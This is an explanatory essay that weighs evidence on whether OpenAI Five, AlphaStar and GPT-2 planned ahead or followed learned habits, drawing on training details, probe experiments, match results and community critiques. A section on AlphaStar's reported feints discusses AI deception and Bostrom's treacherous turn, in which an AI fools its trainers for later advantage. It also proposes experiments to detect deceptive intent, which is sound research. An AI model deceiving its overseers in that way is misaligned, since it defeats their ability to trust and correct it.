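Even with the longest horizon, a reward a day away would have a weight of less than 10⁻⁴⁴. No Dota reward was that far off, since each game ended and everything reset, but the calculation is relevant to the kinds of goals such training could instill.

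This was a long horizon by the standards of the time. OpenAI usually described it as a half-life, the delay after which a reward counts half as much. The half-life is about 70% of the horizon. In the first half of 2018, OpenAI raised the half-life from 46 seconds to five minutes. The paper that had introduced its training method used a half-life of half a second at most.

Berner and colleagues tested whether longer horizons helped. They took a skilled agent that had trained with a horizon of 180 seconds and continued its training with different horizons, including 180 seconds as a comparison. They measured how often each new agent beat the original agent. Win rates rose with the horizon up to the longest they tried, 6 to 12 minutes, but the gains became smaller as the horizon grew. They concluded that training could produce policies that maximize rewards 6 to 12 minutes into the future.

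A later result suggests that the last part of the increase, from 6 to 14 minutes, did not matter much. Berner and colleagues trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch under the final version of the game. Its horizon never exceeded six minutes, yet it beat the final OpenAI Five in more than 98% of games after training with about a fifth as much computation. Rerun had other advantages, since it did not have to adapt to rule changes or recover from earlier experiments with its settings. Still, the researchers counted the increase among the changes that turned out to be unimportant.

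But the horizon is a property of the training objective. The network may have learned to do things that help ten minutes later without representing that benefit, just as someone can follow good advice without knowing the reason for it.

The details of training show how this could happen. Corrections passed back through only 16 steps of the network's memory, about two seconds of play, so no single correction connected an action with its result ten minutes later. But the network also estimated the total discounted reward still to come. Training worked on slices of about 34 seconds and credited each slice with the rewards it contained plus the network's estimate at its end. Suppose teams that lose a certain tower usually lose the game. The network learns to lower its estimate when the tower falls, so actions that lead to its fall become less likely. Then it learns to lower its estimate in positions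 where the tower is about to fall, and so on, further back in the game. After enough games, a defeat at minute 40 can affect a choice at minute 25, even if all the network has at minute 25 is a good sense of which positions are promising.

Because these corrections reached back only a short way, training adjusted what the network remembered mostly according to how useful it was within the next two seconds. So training also did little to directly teach the network to store a plan and carry it out a minute later.

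### Signs of strategy in its games

OpenAI's 2018 claim that OpenAI Five planned for the long term rested partly on how the system played. It would pass up immediate gold to group its heroes and attack towers, and it repeatedly gave up its own safest lane to take control of the enemy's. Professional teams had adopted this lane trade only in the preceding few years. OpenAI took the preference for towers over gold as support for its belief that the system was "truly optimizing over a long horizon".

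The preference for towers is less impressive because the reward function, which the designers set at the start of the project and changed only slightly, rewarded towers directly. A network that gave up some gold for a tower was exchanging a small reward for a larger one a minute or two later. Learning to do this requires training that takes account of rewards more than a few seconds away, but it does not require the network to understand why towers help to win games.

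Training also tended to favor short-term rewards. At one stage the heroes learned to stay together in one lane as a group of five and fight whoever came. This earned more at first but gave up the resources of the other lanes. To discourage it, the designers assigned heroes to lanes at random during training and penalized them for leaving. A later small-scale test suggested that the penalty may not have been needed. But after OpenAI Five lost two games at The International, the game's main tournament, in August 2018, the Indian news site The Wire still observed that its heroes seemed reluctant to split up. Johan Sundstein, who plays for the world champions OG as N0tail, described the same weakness to The Register (2019) after losing to OpenAI Five the following April: "We just had to split them up and exploit their flaws."

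OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) reports that OpenAI Five kept a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of both its games at the tournament, but lost after 45 minutes or more. Against the Brazilian team paiN Gaming, it gave way to what OpenAI called "high-level strategic pushes". It also did worse in longer games among the 24 against human teams that Berner and colleagues list from June 2018 to April 2019. It won all 16 games that ended within 35 minutes but lost five of the eight longer ones, and all five losses came in August 2018.

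This could mean that it was good at fighting and poor at strategy, so opponents who survived the early fights could outplay it. But stronger opponents also tend to last longer, so the length of a game partly reflects the opponent's strength. Berner and colleagues add that the early agent took risks to get ahead and had no way to recover if it fell behind. They describe later versions as playing more like humans, concentrating resources on their strongest heroes and avoiding fights when behind, which looks more like investing for later. The final agent still used items and powerful abilities more readily than people, who often save them for a better opportunity.

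The major change to OpenAI Five between its losses and its win over OG was eight times as much training computation, according to OpenAI (2019). No one added a planning procedure. The final version had played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of Dota against itself. It won 99.9% of its games against the August version, but those games were on the newer release of Dota, which favored the final version.

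Observers mostly attributed OpenAI Five's win over OG to tactics. Dotabuff (2019), a website that analyzes Dota games, concluded that the system won mainly by making correct split-second decisions, such as which enemy to attack together and how long a hero could survive in a fight. Its advantage was probably more in accuracy than speed, since it reacted in 217 milliseconds on average, compared with about 250 for a typical person. Dotabuff also noted that it paid early and often to bring dead heroes back at once, which kept its team ahead in experience. The gaming site Player.One paraphrases Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, as saying that these early payments were unsurprising because AI generally favors short-term gains, while human teams plan for the long term. If the paraphrase is fair, it is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's claim the year before.

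### Reading the hidden state

Playing style can't show whether OpenAI Five was following a plan or a set of good habits, so three OpenAI researchers looked inside the network. In *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019) reasoned that the hidden state was one of the few things that could keep the heroes' actions consistent over longer stretches of a game, so it should contain some trace of any plans the network formed.

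The researchers trained probes, small networks that predicted later events in the game from OpenAI Five's hidden state. The probes predicted whether a hero would help destroy a particular tower, whether the enemy would destroy one of the team's buildings, where on the map a hero would go, how much gold it would gain, and whether it was about to kill or die. For an event such as the fall of a tower, the target value was 1 just before the event and decayed with a horizon of two minutes, so it was about 0.6 one minute before and 0.08 five minutes before. The probes could therefore find evidence of plans for the next minute or two but were poorly suited to finding longer ones.

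Raiman and colleagues tested the probes on 1,000 self-play games, using hidden states from different stages of training. Predictions of the team's own attacks on buildings reached their peak accuracy by about version 10,000 of the network, while predictions of the enemy's attacks kept improving until training ended at version 56,000. Probes on longer-trained versions also made correct predictions further in advance. The abstract describes evidence of planning "minutes" in advance, but the results give a range of 30 to 90 seconds.

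They also applied the probes to the two games against OG. In the first game, the probes predicted an attack on the towers in the middle of the map, and 55 seconds later OpenAI Five was about to destroy them. By then the probes were also predicting attacks on towers inside OG's base, which came 29 seconds later. In the second game, the probes predicted an attack on a tower at the top of the map, and OpenAI Five had reached it 27 seconds later. The predictions then included a tower at the edge of OG's base. After another 36 seconds, an OG hero came to defend that tower, and the probes stopped predicting that the attack would continue.

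A natural reading is that the team makes a plan, carries it out and drops it when the situation changes. The result is also somewhat more convincing because the predictions of attacks did not affect the network's training, so the probes did not put the information there. The exception was the prediction of which team would win. It did affect training, with a small weight, so its accuracy is weaker evidence of what the network learned unprompted.

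But a probe can predict an attack that is already under way. Heroes who will attack a tower in a minute may already be walking toward it with their teammates, and the hidden state contains information about where everyone is. A human spectator could often make the same prediction without access to anyone's intentions. A good control would have been a second probe that received only the game observations. If it predicted attacks equally early, the hidden state would have added nothing. Raiman and colleagues compared hidden states from different stages of training but did not run this control. The improvement with training shows that the network learned to organize information about the game more usefully, which it would need to do to play well by any method.

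The probes also predicted enemy attacks, which cannot be part of the network's own plan. Those predictions must be forecasts, and the predictions of the team's own attacks could be forecasts too. In one example from the OG match, a probe indicated that a hero was likely to die, but the hero escaped, so this prediction was clearly a forecast.

OpenAI's training method gives a reason to expect such forecasts. The network estimated future reward from the same hidden state it used to choose actions, and the reward included points for destroying buildings. Accurate estimates therefore required the hidden state to contain information about which buildings were likely to fall. The probes might have detected this information even if it didn't influence where the heroes went.

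The experimenters could have helped to settle this by changing the part of the hidden state that the probes associated with an attack on the top tower, so that it indicated the middle one. If the heroes had then turned toward the middle, the information would have been guiding their actions, and if not, it would only have been describing what they were already doing. Raiman and colleagues changed nothing inside the network, although researchers later ran causal interventions like this on other game-playing networks.

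The "situational awareness" in their title refers to knowledge of the game, which is narrower than readers interested in the treacherous turn may assume. For example, the network came to represent actions with similar effects in similar ways. The researchers did not look for any representation of the fact that it was an AI in training.

### The public Arena

OpenAI knew that its earlier one-against-one bot had been vulnerable to clever strategies, but it did not know whether the five-hero system was too. To find out, it opened OpenAI Five to the public from 18 to 21 April 2019, in an event called the Arena. This tested how the system coped with people trying to find its weaknesses, which the match against OG and the probes did not. OpenAI Five lost 42 of the 7,257 games, to 29 of the 3,193 teams that played.

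Without the 3,140 abandoned games, OpenAI Five won 4,075 of 4,117, or about 99.0%, compared with the advertised 99.4%. The higher figure is probably closer to the truth, because people tended to abandon games they were losing, sometimes as soon as they saw which heroes they had to play against, though a few left for technical or personal reasons. The system looks about equally strong either way, although most of its opponents were far weaker than the professionals it had played before.

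OpenAI Five's losses are more informative than its win rate. According to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*, people played about 459 games before a team won. The esports site ONE Esports identifies that team as Alpha Red, Thai professionals who won in 45 minutes. The game's length resembles that of OpenAI Five's defeats the previous August, though a single game is weak evidence.

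Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reported that one team beat OpenAI Five ten times. Luck is unlikely to explain this. The Arena was open for 78 hours, long enough for about a hundred 45-minute games without a break. A team with a 1% chance of winning each game would win about once in that many games. So this team was either much stronger than the others or had found something that worked repeatedly. The other 28 successful teams shared the remaining 32 victories, so most of them won only once.

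In another part of the Arena, people played on teams with copies of the network. The network had trained only with copies of itself as teammates, and OpenAI was surprised at how well it played with people. The commentator Jorien van der Heijden, known as Sheever, had tried this at the OG event. She said one of her computer-controlled teammates "gave his life for me at some point" and, partly joking, described what the hero must have been thinking. By the end of training, teammates shared all rewards equally, so a hero's death reduced its own reward no more than its teammates', and training did not discourage a sacrifice that helped the team.

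OpenAI Five could play with unfamiliar teammates and against thousands of unfamiliar opponents, which shows that it had learned more than a few memorized sequences. Its designers had encouraged this by varying the heroes, their starting strength and their items between training games. But a large bundle of heuristics trained on so much variety could be robust too. Details of the 42 losses would help distinguish such a bundle from a planner, especially whether the team that beat OpenAI Five ten times kept provoking the same mistake. Berner and colleagues counted the losses but did not describe the tactics behind them.

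## Did AlphaStar have a strategy, or a set of rehearsed responses?

AlphaStar's mistakes are easier to study than OpenAI Five's. DeepMind published the replays of AlphaStar's online games, and StarCraft players went through them, whereas Berner and colleagues did not describe the tactics that beat OpenAI Five. Some of AlphaStar's mistakes were so odd that people questioned whether it had a strategy at all or only well-practiced routines.

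In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, construct bases and build armies, and a player who loses every building loses the game. Each player picks one of three races, Protoss, Terran or Zerg, which have different units and buildings. Players see only what is near their own units, so they must scout to learn what the opponent is preparing. AlphaStar, like OpenAI Five, used a network with a memory and no search. DeepMind presented a preliminary version that beat two professionals in January 2019, and a finished version that October.

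### Learning from human games

Trial and error alone works badly in StarCraft because many strategies work only once all their parts are in place. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a network that has learned to fight well with ground units. If it tries air units, it uses them badly and loses more often, so training pushes it back to ground units. It would have to get thousands of steps right by chance before switching to air units helped it win more often.

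DeepMind therefore began with imitation. It trained one network for each race to predict every action in 971,000 replays of games by fairly strong players, then continued training on 16,000 games won by very strong players. These networks had never been rewarded for winning, yet they ranked above 84% of human players on the game's public ladder, which rates players by their results.

The team also extracted a summary of the player's strategy from each replay, which they called z. It contained the first 20 units and buildings in order, and which units, buildings and upgrades appeared during the game. The network received z as an extra input, so it learned how people play when they follow a particular plan.

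Reinforcement learning then trained the network both to win and to play somewhat like a person. The reward was +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Unlike OpenAI Five's training, this used no discount, so the final result counted fully even in the first minute. In some games, the team also gave the network a z from a human game and rewarded it for building similar things in a similar order. Throughout training, they penalized it for moving away from the imitation network's action probabilities.

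Small-scale tests, on one map with Protoss only, show how much the human data mattered. On a scale where a program that does nothing scores 0, Vinyals and colleagues measured these ratings:

| Player | Rating |
|---|---|
| Trained without human data | 149 |
| The game's built-in "very easy" opponent | 418 |
| The game's built-in "elite" opponent | 603 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning starting from the imitation network | 1,020 |
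| The same, with the penalty for departing from human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with z as well | 1,540 |

These runs were much shorter than the full training, so an agent without human data might have improved eventually. Still, AlphaZero had reached superhuman chess starting from random moves, and AlphaStar's method could not do the same for StarCraft at this scale. Much of what looks like strategy in AlphaStar's games probably came from people. In matches, DeepMind did not give the network a z, so it chose its own opening, but from a repertoire it had learned mostly from human games.

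### The league

Plain self-play can also lead an agent in circles, which DeepMind explains with rock-paper-scissors. An agent that prefers rock will soon face a copy that has learned to play paper. Later copies switch to scissors, and then back to rock. Each version beats the one before it but forgets how to beat older ones. StarCraft has similar cycles, in which one army beats a second, the second beats a third, and the third beats the first. In the small-scale tests, plain self-play produced an agent almost as strong as the mixed method DeepMind adopted (1,519 against 1,540). But its win rate against the past version that gave it the most trouble averaged 46%, compared with 71% for the mixed method.

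DeepMind's solution was a league, a growing collection of frozen copies of earlier agents that the current agents keep playing. Picking opponents evenly from the league would waste many games on copies that the agent already beats. Instead, a learning agent A meets a frozen opponent B with probability

f(w_B) / Σ_C f(w_C)

where w_B is A's chance of beating B and the sum runs over all the candidate opponents C. The usual choice of f is (1 − w)^p, with p a positive number that sets how strongly the rule favors hard opponents. An alternative, w(1 − w), favors opponents of about the agent's own level. Suppose that there are only three opponents, and A beats them 90%, 50% and 20% of the time.

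| A's chance of winning | Even choice | (1 − w)^p with p = 1 | (1 − w)^p with p = 2 | w(1 − w) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33% | 7% | 1% | 18% |
| 50% | 33% | 36% | 28% | 50% |
| 20% | 33% | 57% | 71% | 32% |

Under either formula, A plays no games against an opponent it always beats. With the usual formula, A does not improve much by beating weak opponents more thoroughly. It has to become hard for every opponent in the league to beat, including a rare one whose single trick works against it.

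Each race in the league had one main agent, which was supposed to beat everyone, and three exploiters, which existed only to find such tricks. Half of the main agent's games used the rule above, 35% were self-play, and the rest were mostly against old opponents it could no longer beat. One of the exploiters, the "main exploiter", trained against the main agents and was reset to the imitation network whenever it found a winning approach or ran out of time. The other two, the "league exploiters", looked for strategies that beat the whole league. DeepMind trained these 12 agents for 44 days and saved almost 900 frozen copies. In the small-scale tests, adding main exploiters raised the main agent's rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824.

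In the preliminary version of AlphaStar, according to *An Overdue Post on AlphaStar, Part 2* (Irpan, 2019), each agent had a slightly different reward, which in some cases included a bonus for beating particular rivals. In the finished version, the types of agent differed mainly in which opponents they played and how often they started over.

A human player might think, "If I attack early, they will defend with these units, so I should do something else." In AlphaStar's league training, the same sequence plays out over many games. An exploiter agent finds a defense that beats the early attack, a frozen copy of the exploiter joins the league, and the main agent plays against that copy repeatedly until the main agent stops losing. This process doesn't require the main agent to consider the opponent's reply during a game, although it might learn to.

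### What the wins show

DeepMind tested the finished agents on the ladder under anonymous accounts, with 30 games for each race. Vinyals and colleagues rated them above 99.8% of ranked players, in Grandmaster, the top league. The table gives wins and, in brackets, the rating those results imply.

| AlphaStar's race | All opponents | Against Protoss | Against Terran | Against Zerg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
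| Protoss | 25 of 30 (6,275) | 11 of 14 (6,196) | 4 of 4 (no rating) | 10 of 12 (6,297) |
| Terran | 18 of 30 (6,048) | 4 of 8 (5,991) | 4 of 7 (6,209) | 10 of 15 (5,971) |
| Zerg | 18 of 30 (5,835) | 8 of 14 (5,755) | 5 of 10 (5,531) | 5 of 6 (6,500) |

By the same calculation, Dario Wünsch, a professional who plays as TLO and lost to AlphaStar in the preliminary matches, had a rating of 6,334. AlphaStar was therefore slightly weaker than he was when it played its best race, and considerably weaker when it played Zerg. Opponents on the ladder did not know whom they were playing and could not practice against AlphaStar, so, as Vinyals and colleagues note, the test does not directly measure how easily people could exploit it in repeated games.

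The earlier 10–0 result against professionals is weaker evidence about planning than the ladder results, because speed probably decided it. Korzekwa (2019) analyzed the five games against Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* and found 14 occasions on which AlphaStar averaged more than 400 actions a minute over five seconds of combat, with perfect accuracy and no wasted clicks. He could not confirm that any human professional had exceeded 400 to 450 in combat, and one had won a tournament game with a combat peak of 215. A player with that much control over each unit can win with a mediocre plan. AlphaStar also did things the professionals had not met before, such as producing unusually many of one unit. The AI researcher Vanessa Volz pointed out that it might have been "out-surprising" them rather than out-thinking them (Rock Paper Shotgun,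 *Google DeepMind AI beats StarCraft 2 pros 10-1*).

For the ladder, DeepMind limited the agent to 22 actions in any five seconds and made it move a camera to see parts of the map in detail. Wünsch, who advised on the limits and is a co-author of the paper, thought its control was excellent but no longer superhuman. The limits may have improved its strategy. In the small-scale tests, doubling the permitted number of actions lowered the agent's rating from 1,540 to 1,411, possibly because it then spent more of its training refining combat and less learning varied strategies.

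Some players thought the argument about speed missed the point. A former semi-professional, commenting on Korzekwa's article on the forum LessWrong, wrote that skill in StarCraft is the ability to work out very quickly which actions are needed. A beginner takes seconds over a decision that a professional makes almost at once. If so, human professionals also rely heavily on practiced responses, and relying on them doesn't by itself set AlphaStar apart. It would differ from professionals if it couldn't do anything else when a practiced response failed.

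Korzekwa concluded that either AI can plan for the long term and balance competing priorities, or some tasks that seem to need those abilities do not. AlphaStar's training suggests another possibility, that StarCraft may well need planning but human players and league training could have supplied much of it before the match began.

### The argument that AlphaStar only rehearsed

*AlphaStar: Impressive for RL progress, not for AGI progress*, a November 2019 LessWrong post by someone who used to watch a lot of StarCraft, argued that AlphaStar had only a few solid builds, or planned orders of construction, with each race. It said AlphaStar executed these at Grandmaster level but did not adjust them much to what the opponent did. RL is reinforcement learning, and AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with abilities as broad as a person's. The critic was still impressed that reinforcement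 learning had worked at all in such a complicated game, and thought AlphaStar must have learned concepts such as "stay out of the range of that unit".

The critic's explanation was that nothing in AlphaStar worked out how an opponent might answer a move and then chose a different move for that reason. The league made the correction between games, as agents with the better move replaced agents with the worse one. (In the finished version, training adjusted the main agents and never replaced them, but the argument is the same.) Exploring as many strategies as people do in this way might take more computation than even DeepMind could afford. The critic therefore expected AlphaStar to have no good answer to strategies that had never come up in the league, and to be bad at choosing a strategy based on what its scouts found.

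Zerg needs that second ability most, according to the critic, and AlphaStar's Zerg agents had settled into early attacks that are easy to defeat if the opponent expects them. AlphaStar's Protoss and Terran agents had therefore never practiced against a Zerg player who aims for a long game, and would do worse against human Zerg players than against humans playing the other races.

The ladder results support only part of this criticism. Zerg was AlphaStar's weakest race. But its Protoss agent did slightly better against Zerg than against Protoss, and its Terran agent had about the same rating against both. The two agents played 12 and 15 games against Zerg, too few to rule out a modest weakness, but the results don't show the one the critic described.

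DeepMind also tested the main agents against 17 strategies held out of training, such as a rush with defensive cannons, and the agents got better against them as training went on. This is evidence that AlphaStar could respond to strategies it hadn't met. The evidence is weaker than it seems, though, because the test strategies came from the same kind of human build statistics that the agents had trained with, and a human opponent can try something stranger.

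In the critic's most memorable example, AlphaStar, playing Terran, had trapped newly built units behind its own factories. Terran players can lift their factories and move them, but AlphaStar destroyed one and immediately began to rebuild it, before the units had left. Commenters traced the replay to the version that DeepMind had tested midway through training, not the final agent. The example is still fair, because that version was already in the top 0.5% of players.

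Another commenter described a similar failure at the entrance to the base. Terran players often place supply depots there, which they can raise like a gate to keep enemies out. AlphaStar had learned to build depots there and raise them when attacked, but it had not connected these actions to the purpose of keeping enemies out. It left a gap in the wall and raised the depots only after enemy units had run through.

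These errors fit a bundle of heuristics well, since AlphaStar performed a useful routine where it made no sense. But systems that look ahead can also make strange mistakes. AlphaGo had a hand-written search and still played a run of senseless-looking moves in its fourth game against Lee. A planner that did not understand how buildings block movement would also trap its own units. The rebuilt factory is better evidence against planning, because rebuilding it undid what the agent had just achieved, and even a poor planner should normally finish one plan before starting another that cancels it.

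### Could training have taught it to reason?

The critic also made the much stronger claim that the known kinds of reinforcement learning could never produce real causal reasoning, and could at best produce a policy that acts as if it had reasoned.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano disagreed in the comments. He thought causal reasoning was another type of computation that training could eventually find, though perhaps slowly. He thought the important questions were how large a network would have to be and whether it could learn by copying people instead of by trial and error. He put AlphaStar's policy at about 80 million parameters and guessed that matching a human would take roughly a trillion to a quadrillion. (Vinyals and colleagues give 139 million, of which AlphaStar used 55 million when playing.) On this view, AlphaStar blundered because its network was small.

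Christiano also asked what distinguishes "if I see X, I do Y" from the play of AlphaGo Zero's network, which played Go at a professional level without search, even in positions that had never come up in training. A commenter suggested that the network differed from AlphaStar in its training data. The Go network had learned from the results of a search, so it had benefited from many continuations that were never played, while AlphaStar had learned only from its own games and those of humans. The reply was that search speeds up learning, perhaps by a factor of ten, but does not change what a network can learn.

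A network that learns only from serious players' games may never see how to answer a crude trick, because serious players rarely try tricks that their peers easily defeat. Search helps to fill this gap. DeepMind used exploiter agents partly to supply such tricks, but they could supply only the ones they found.

The critic conceded that reinforcement learning might produce a system that learns to reason, but said this would take a prohibitive amount of computation with the methods of the time. The remaining disagreement is about how much computation is needed, which in Hubinger and colleagues' formula depends on how varied the situations are. The league made the situations more varied, but the imitation penalty kept the agents close to human play, which may have favored ready-made responses.

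AlphaStar was also more responsive than the post suggested. One commenter first wrote that it watched for approaching armies but did not look at the opponent's buildings, which is what players usually mean by scouting. The commenter withdrew this after seeing Oriol Vinyals, who led the project, and Wünsch discuss the games on a StarCraft talk show. They had shown AlphaStar checking whether a Zerg opponent had built a lair, which gives access to more advanced units. They also said that it was worse at scouting than at other things and that this held back some of its strategies. Scouting is compatible with both pictures of a trained network, because "if you see a lair, build these units" can itself be a learned response. But it shows that AlphaStar's actions were partly aimed at getting information, and that it wasn't simply following a build regardless of the opponent.

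### The games against Serral

The critic had also accused DeepMind of giving up while appearing to claim victory, because David Silver had said the lab "may rest at this point". Soon afterwards, a newer version of AlphaStar beat Serral, the 2018 world champion, in four games out of five. The critic admitted that the accusation had been wrong but stood by the rest of the analysis.

AlphaStar won all three of its games as Protoss through excellent economic management and unit control. But it left gaps between its buildings that let Zerg units in to kill its workers, and in one game it lost an entire army because it had built the wrong units. It won its one game as Zerg with an early attack that barely succeeded. In its one game as Terran, it built units suited to stopping an early Zerg attack, and when Serral produced a stronger late-game army, it kept building the same units until it lost.

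The Terran loss supports the critic's account more than the ladder statistics do. A player who compared the likely results of different armies should have noticed that its current army kept dying. If AlphaStar's own Zerg agents always attacked early, its Terran agent had little reason to learn another response. But this is only one game, and the critic already had a theory when interpreting it.

The four wins do not show that AlphaStar was better than Serral at strategy either. According to another commenter, Serral had no warm-up and was not using his own equipment, and a professional streamer won seven of ten games against AlphaStar at the same event. The commenter thought the streamer had more or less figured AlphaStar out by the end. If that is right, a person could identify one of AlphaStar's habits and keep exploiting it, a weakness the ladder test could not detect.

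### Did it learn to feint?

A player feints by threatening an attack in one place to draw the enemy's army there, then attacking somewhere else. Surveys of AI deception, including one by Park and colleagues (2023), cite the claim that AlphaStar learned to feint. If it did, that might seem like a step toward the treacherous turn, since AlphaStar would have caused an opponent to believe something false for its own advantage.

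The Nature paper does not help much in checking the claim. Vinyals and colleagues report win rates, ratings and the mix of units the agents built, but they describe no feints and do not measure how often an opponent moved an army in response to one. In a related example from the talk show with Vinyals and Wünsch, AlphaStar tried to hide a dark shrine, a building that lets Protoss produce invisible units, but the opponent found it. However, a viewer who had analyzed many of the replays had not seen AlphaStar fake an attack while secretly switching to a different kind of army, as strong human players do.

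AlphaStar could have learned to feint without representing what its opponent believes, so even a clear feint would have several possible explanations. Human players routinely deceive their opponents, so the imitation stage could have taught AlphaStar to send a few units to one side of the map before attacking on the other. Reinforcement learning would then strengthen the habit if it won games. During training, though not in matches, the part of the network that estimated the outcome also received the opponent's view of the game. The estimate could therefore rise as soon as an opponent's army left to meet a decoy, and training would make the decoy more likely next time.

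To intend to deceive, AlphaStar would have to choose the decoy because it expects the opponent to see it and draw the wrong conclusion. Experimenters could test this by arranging positions in which the opponent plainly has no unit near enough to see the decoy, and checking whether AlphaStar still sends it. If it does, it is probably following a habit. If it holds the decoy back until an enemy scout appears, it is at least taking account of what the opponent can see, although training could teach that as a habit too. A more direct test would be to look for a representation of the opponent's beliefs inside the network, then change it and check whether the attack moves.

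Another difference is that an AI making Bostrom's treacherous turn fools the people who train it, for the sake of something it wants later. AlphaStar's opponents in training were other agents, and fooling them within a game was a legitimate way to earn the reward its designers had chosen. That reward did not depend on anything after the end of the current game.

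## What did GPT-2, a system trained only to predict text, suggest about agency?

GPT-2 was trained only to predict the next word in web pages, not to win a game, yet it could answer questions, summarize articles and continue stories. This suggested that AI might become very capable without becoming an agent.

### How next-word prediction works

Given the words "I grew up in Athens. I speak fluent", GPT-2 assigns a probability to each of 50,257 pieces of text that could come next, some of them whole words and others fragments. During training, the network receives a penalty of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next on the web page. With 60% on "Greek" and 40% on "English", the penalty is 0.51 if the page has "Greek" and 0.92 if it has "English". Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the average penalty.

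Suppose that 80% of the people who write this sentence go on with "Greek" and 20% with "English". The average penalty for three different forecasts is then:

| Probability for "Greek" | Probability for "English" | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.59 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.50 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.93 |

The best prediction matches what writers do. If 20% of them make the same mistake, it gives that mistake a 20% probability, because the training penalty depends only on the text, not on whether it is true or useful.

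To write a passage, the program picks a word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats with the longer text. GPT-2 could take in at most 1,024 words or pieces of words at a time, and it carried nothing over from one passage to the next.

An action in Dota 2 changes what happens next, but GPT-2's predictions during training did not change the text that followed, so training never favored a prediction for its effects. Training could still lead the network to process early words in ways that helped it predict later ones, and researchers have since looked for this kind of planning inside language models.

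### What GPT-2 could do

The full GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion parameters, roughly ten times as many as OpenAI Five. It was trained on 40 gigabytes of text from about 8 million web pages. Radford, Wu and colleagues chose the pages from links that Reddit users had posted and other users had rated at least moderately well (*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, 2019). OpenAI at first released only a much smaller model because it was worried about malicious uses of the full one.

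Radford and colleagues then tested GPT-2 on tasks without any further training. They put the task into the prompt and let the network continue.

| Task | Prompt | GPT-2's score | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | The passage, the conversation so far and "A:" | 55 | About 89 for people |
| French to English | Some example translations, then a French sentence | 11.5 | 33.5 for the best system that learned without paired translations |
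| Summarizing news | The article, then "TL;DR:" | 21.4 | 21.0 for three random sentences from the article |
| Factual questions | Some example questions and answers | 4.1% correct | At most 1.0% for the smallest version of the model |

The first three scores measure overlap with answers, translations or summaries that people wrote. Most of these results are poor, but the first impressed researchers because it matched or beat three of four comparison systems, which had learned from more than 127,000 example questions.

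Prediction can teach such tasks because people demonstrate them in ordinary writing. Some web pages quote a French sentence and then add "which translates as" and an English version. A network that can translate a little will predict the English version better than one that can't. Radford and colleagues had deliberately removed pages in other languages, so GPT-2 learned its small amount of translation mostly from the about 10 megabytes of French that remained. Similarly, people online often write "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read) before a summary. When GPT-2 was given articles without "TL;DR" at the end, its summarization score fell from 21.4 to 15.0.

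GPT-2 did more than repeat its training text. On average, 3.2% of the eight-word sequences in standard test texts also appeared in its training data, a smaller overlap than those tests had with their own training sets. But Radford and colleagues also found that GPT-2's best result, on answering questions about a passage, often relied on simple heuristics, such as answering a "who" question with a name from the passage. This is close to the bundle of heuristics described in the dispute over game-playing systems.

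### Did it understand what it wrote?

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, was among the most impressed. In Slate Star Codex's *Do Neural Nets Dream Of Electric Hobbits?* (2019), he argued that modeling language requires modeling the world. One of OpenAI's prompts had Legolas and Gimli, from *The Lord of the Rings*, advancing on some orcs. GPT-2 brought in Aragorn, Gandalf and the Ring, none of which the prompt mentioned, and had the heroes win and make speeches about it. But characters came and went for no reason, and the number of Rings changed from one to two. Alexander compared the story to a dream. On one theory, the brain constantly predicts its sensations, and in dreams it goes on predicting without sensations to correct it. GPT-2 likewise starts from a prompt and continues with nothing to check its predictions against. He also suggested, more simply, that this may just be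 the kind of text a weak prediction machine produces.

A machine learning researcher wrote to Scott Alexander that GPT-2 was only a statistical pattern matcher that blended up the internet. Alexander replied in *GPT-2 As Step Toward General Intelligence*, which SSC Podcast (2019) released as audio. He argued that a careless plagiarist copies a sentence, a better one changes some words, and the best takes only the underlying idea and expresses it afresh, which nobody calls plagiarism. He thought people learn to write battle scenes in the same way, and that GPT-2 did it less well because it was less powerful. He stressed that nobody had taught GPT-2 to count from one to five or to turn a phrase into an acronym, and that it gained these abilities by learning to predict words.

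He applied the idea to an extreme case, the unsolved problem of whether P equals NP. With nearly unlimited computation and example proofs, a network could become extremely good at predicting the next step of a proof. He argued that the simplest way to do that would probably be to contain a model of mathematics, or of the minds of mathematicians. If asked to continue a proof that P does not equal NP, such a network might produce one.

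This argument doesn't require the system to have goals, but it does require something like planning, because mathematicians plan their proofs and a good enough imitation of one would have to do the same. Its weak point is the assumption that training would find the simplest accurate model. A real network with limited data might instead rely on many partial patterns. Hubinger and colleagues' formula suggests that more varied proofs would favor the general method, but it doesn't show how varied they would have to be.

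Sarah Constantin, a writer with graduate training in mathematics, drew a different lesson in *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences* (2019). OpenAI's samples all looked normal to her when she skimmed them, but they stopped making sense when she concentrated. A fake news story about unicorns named them after their "distinctive horn" and in the next sentence said they had four horns. In the Tolkien passage, the morning mist cleared and the day turned to dusk. The contradictions are more significant because OpenAI had picked these as good samples.

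Constantin concluded that GPT-2 could pass for human with people who weren't paying close attention, and that much human talk is no deeper than what it writes. She had interviewed job applicants who all seemed bright in conversation, but most could not solve a simple math problem. She thought machine learning could achieve effortless pattern recognition but generally not yet effortful attention or explicit reasoning. GPT-2 would therefore lack most of what a planner needs, since a planner has to remember what has already happened and check whether the next step fits. The only goals that worried her were those of people who might use such systems to deceive others easily.

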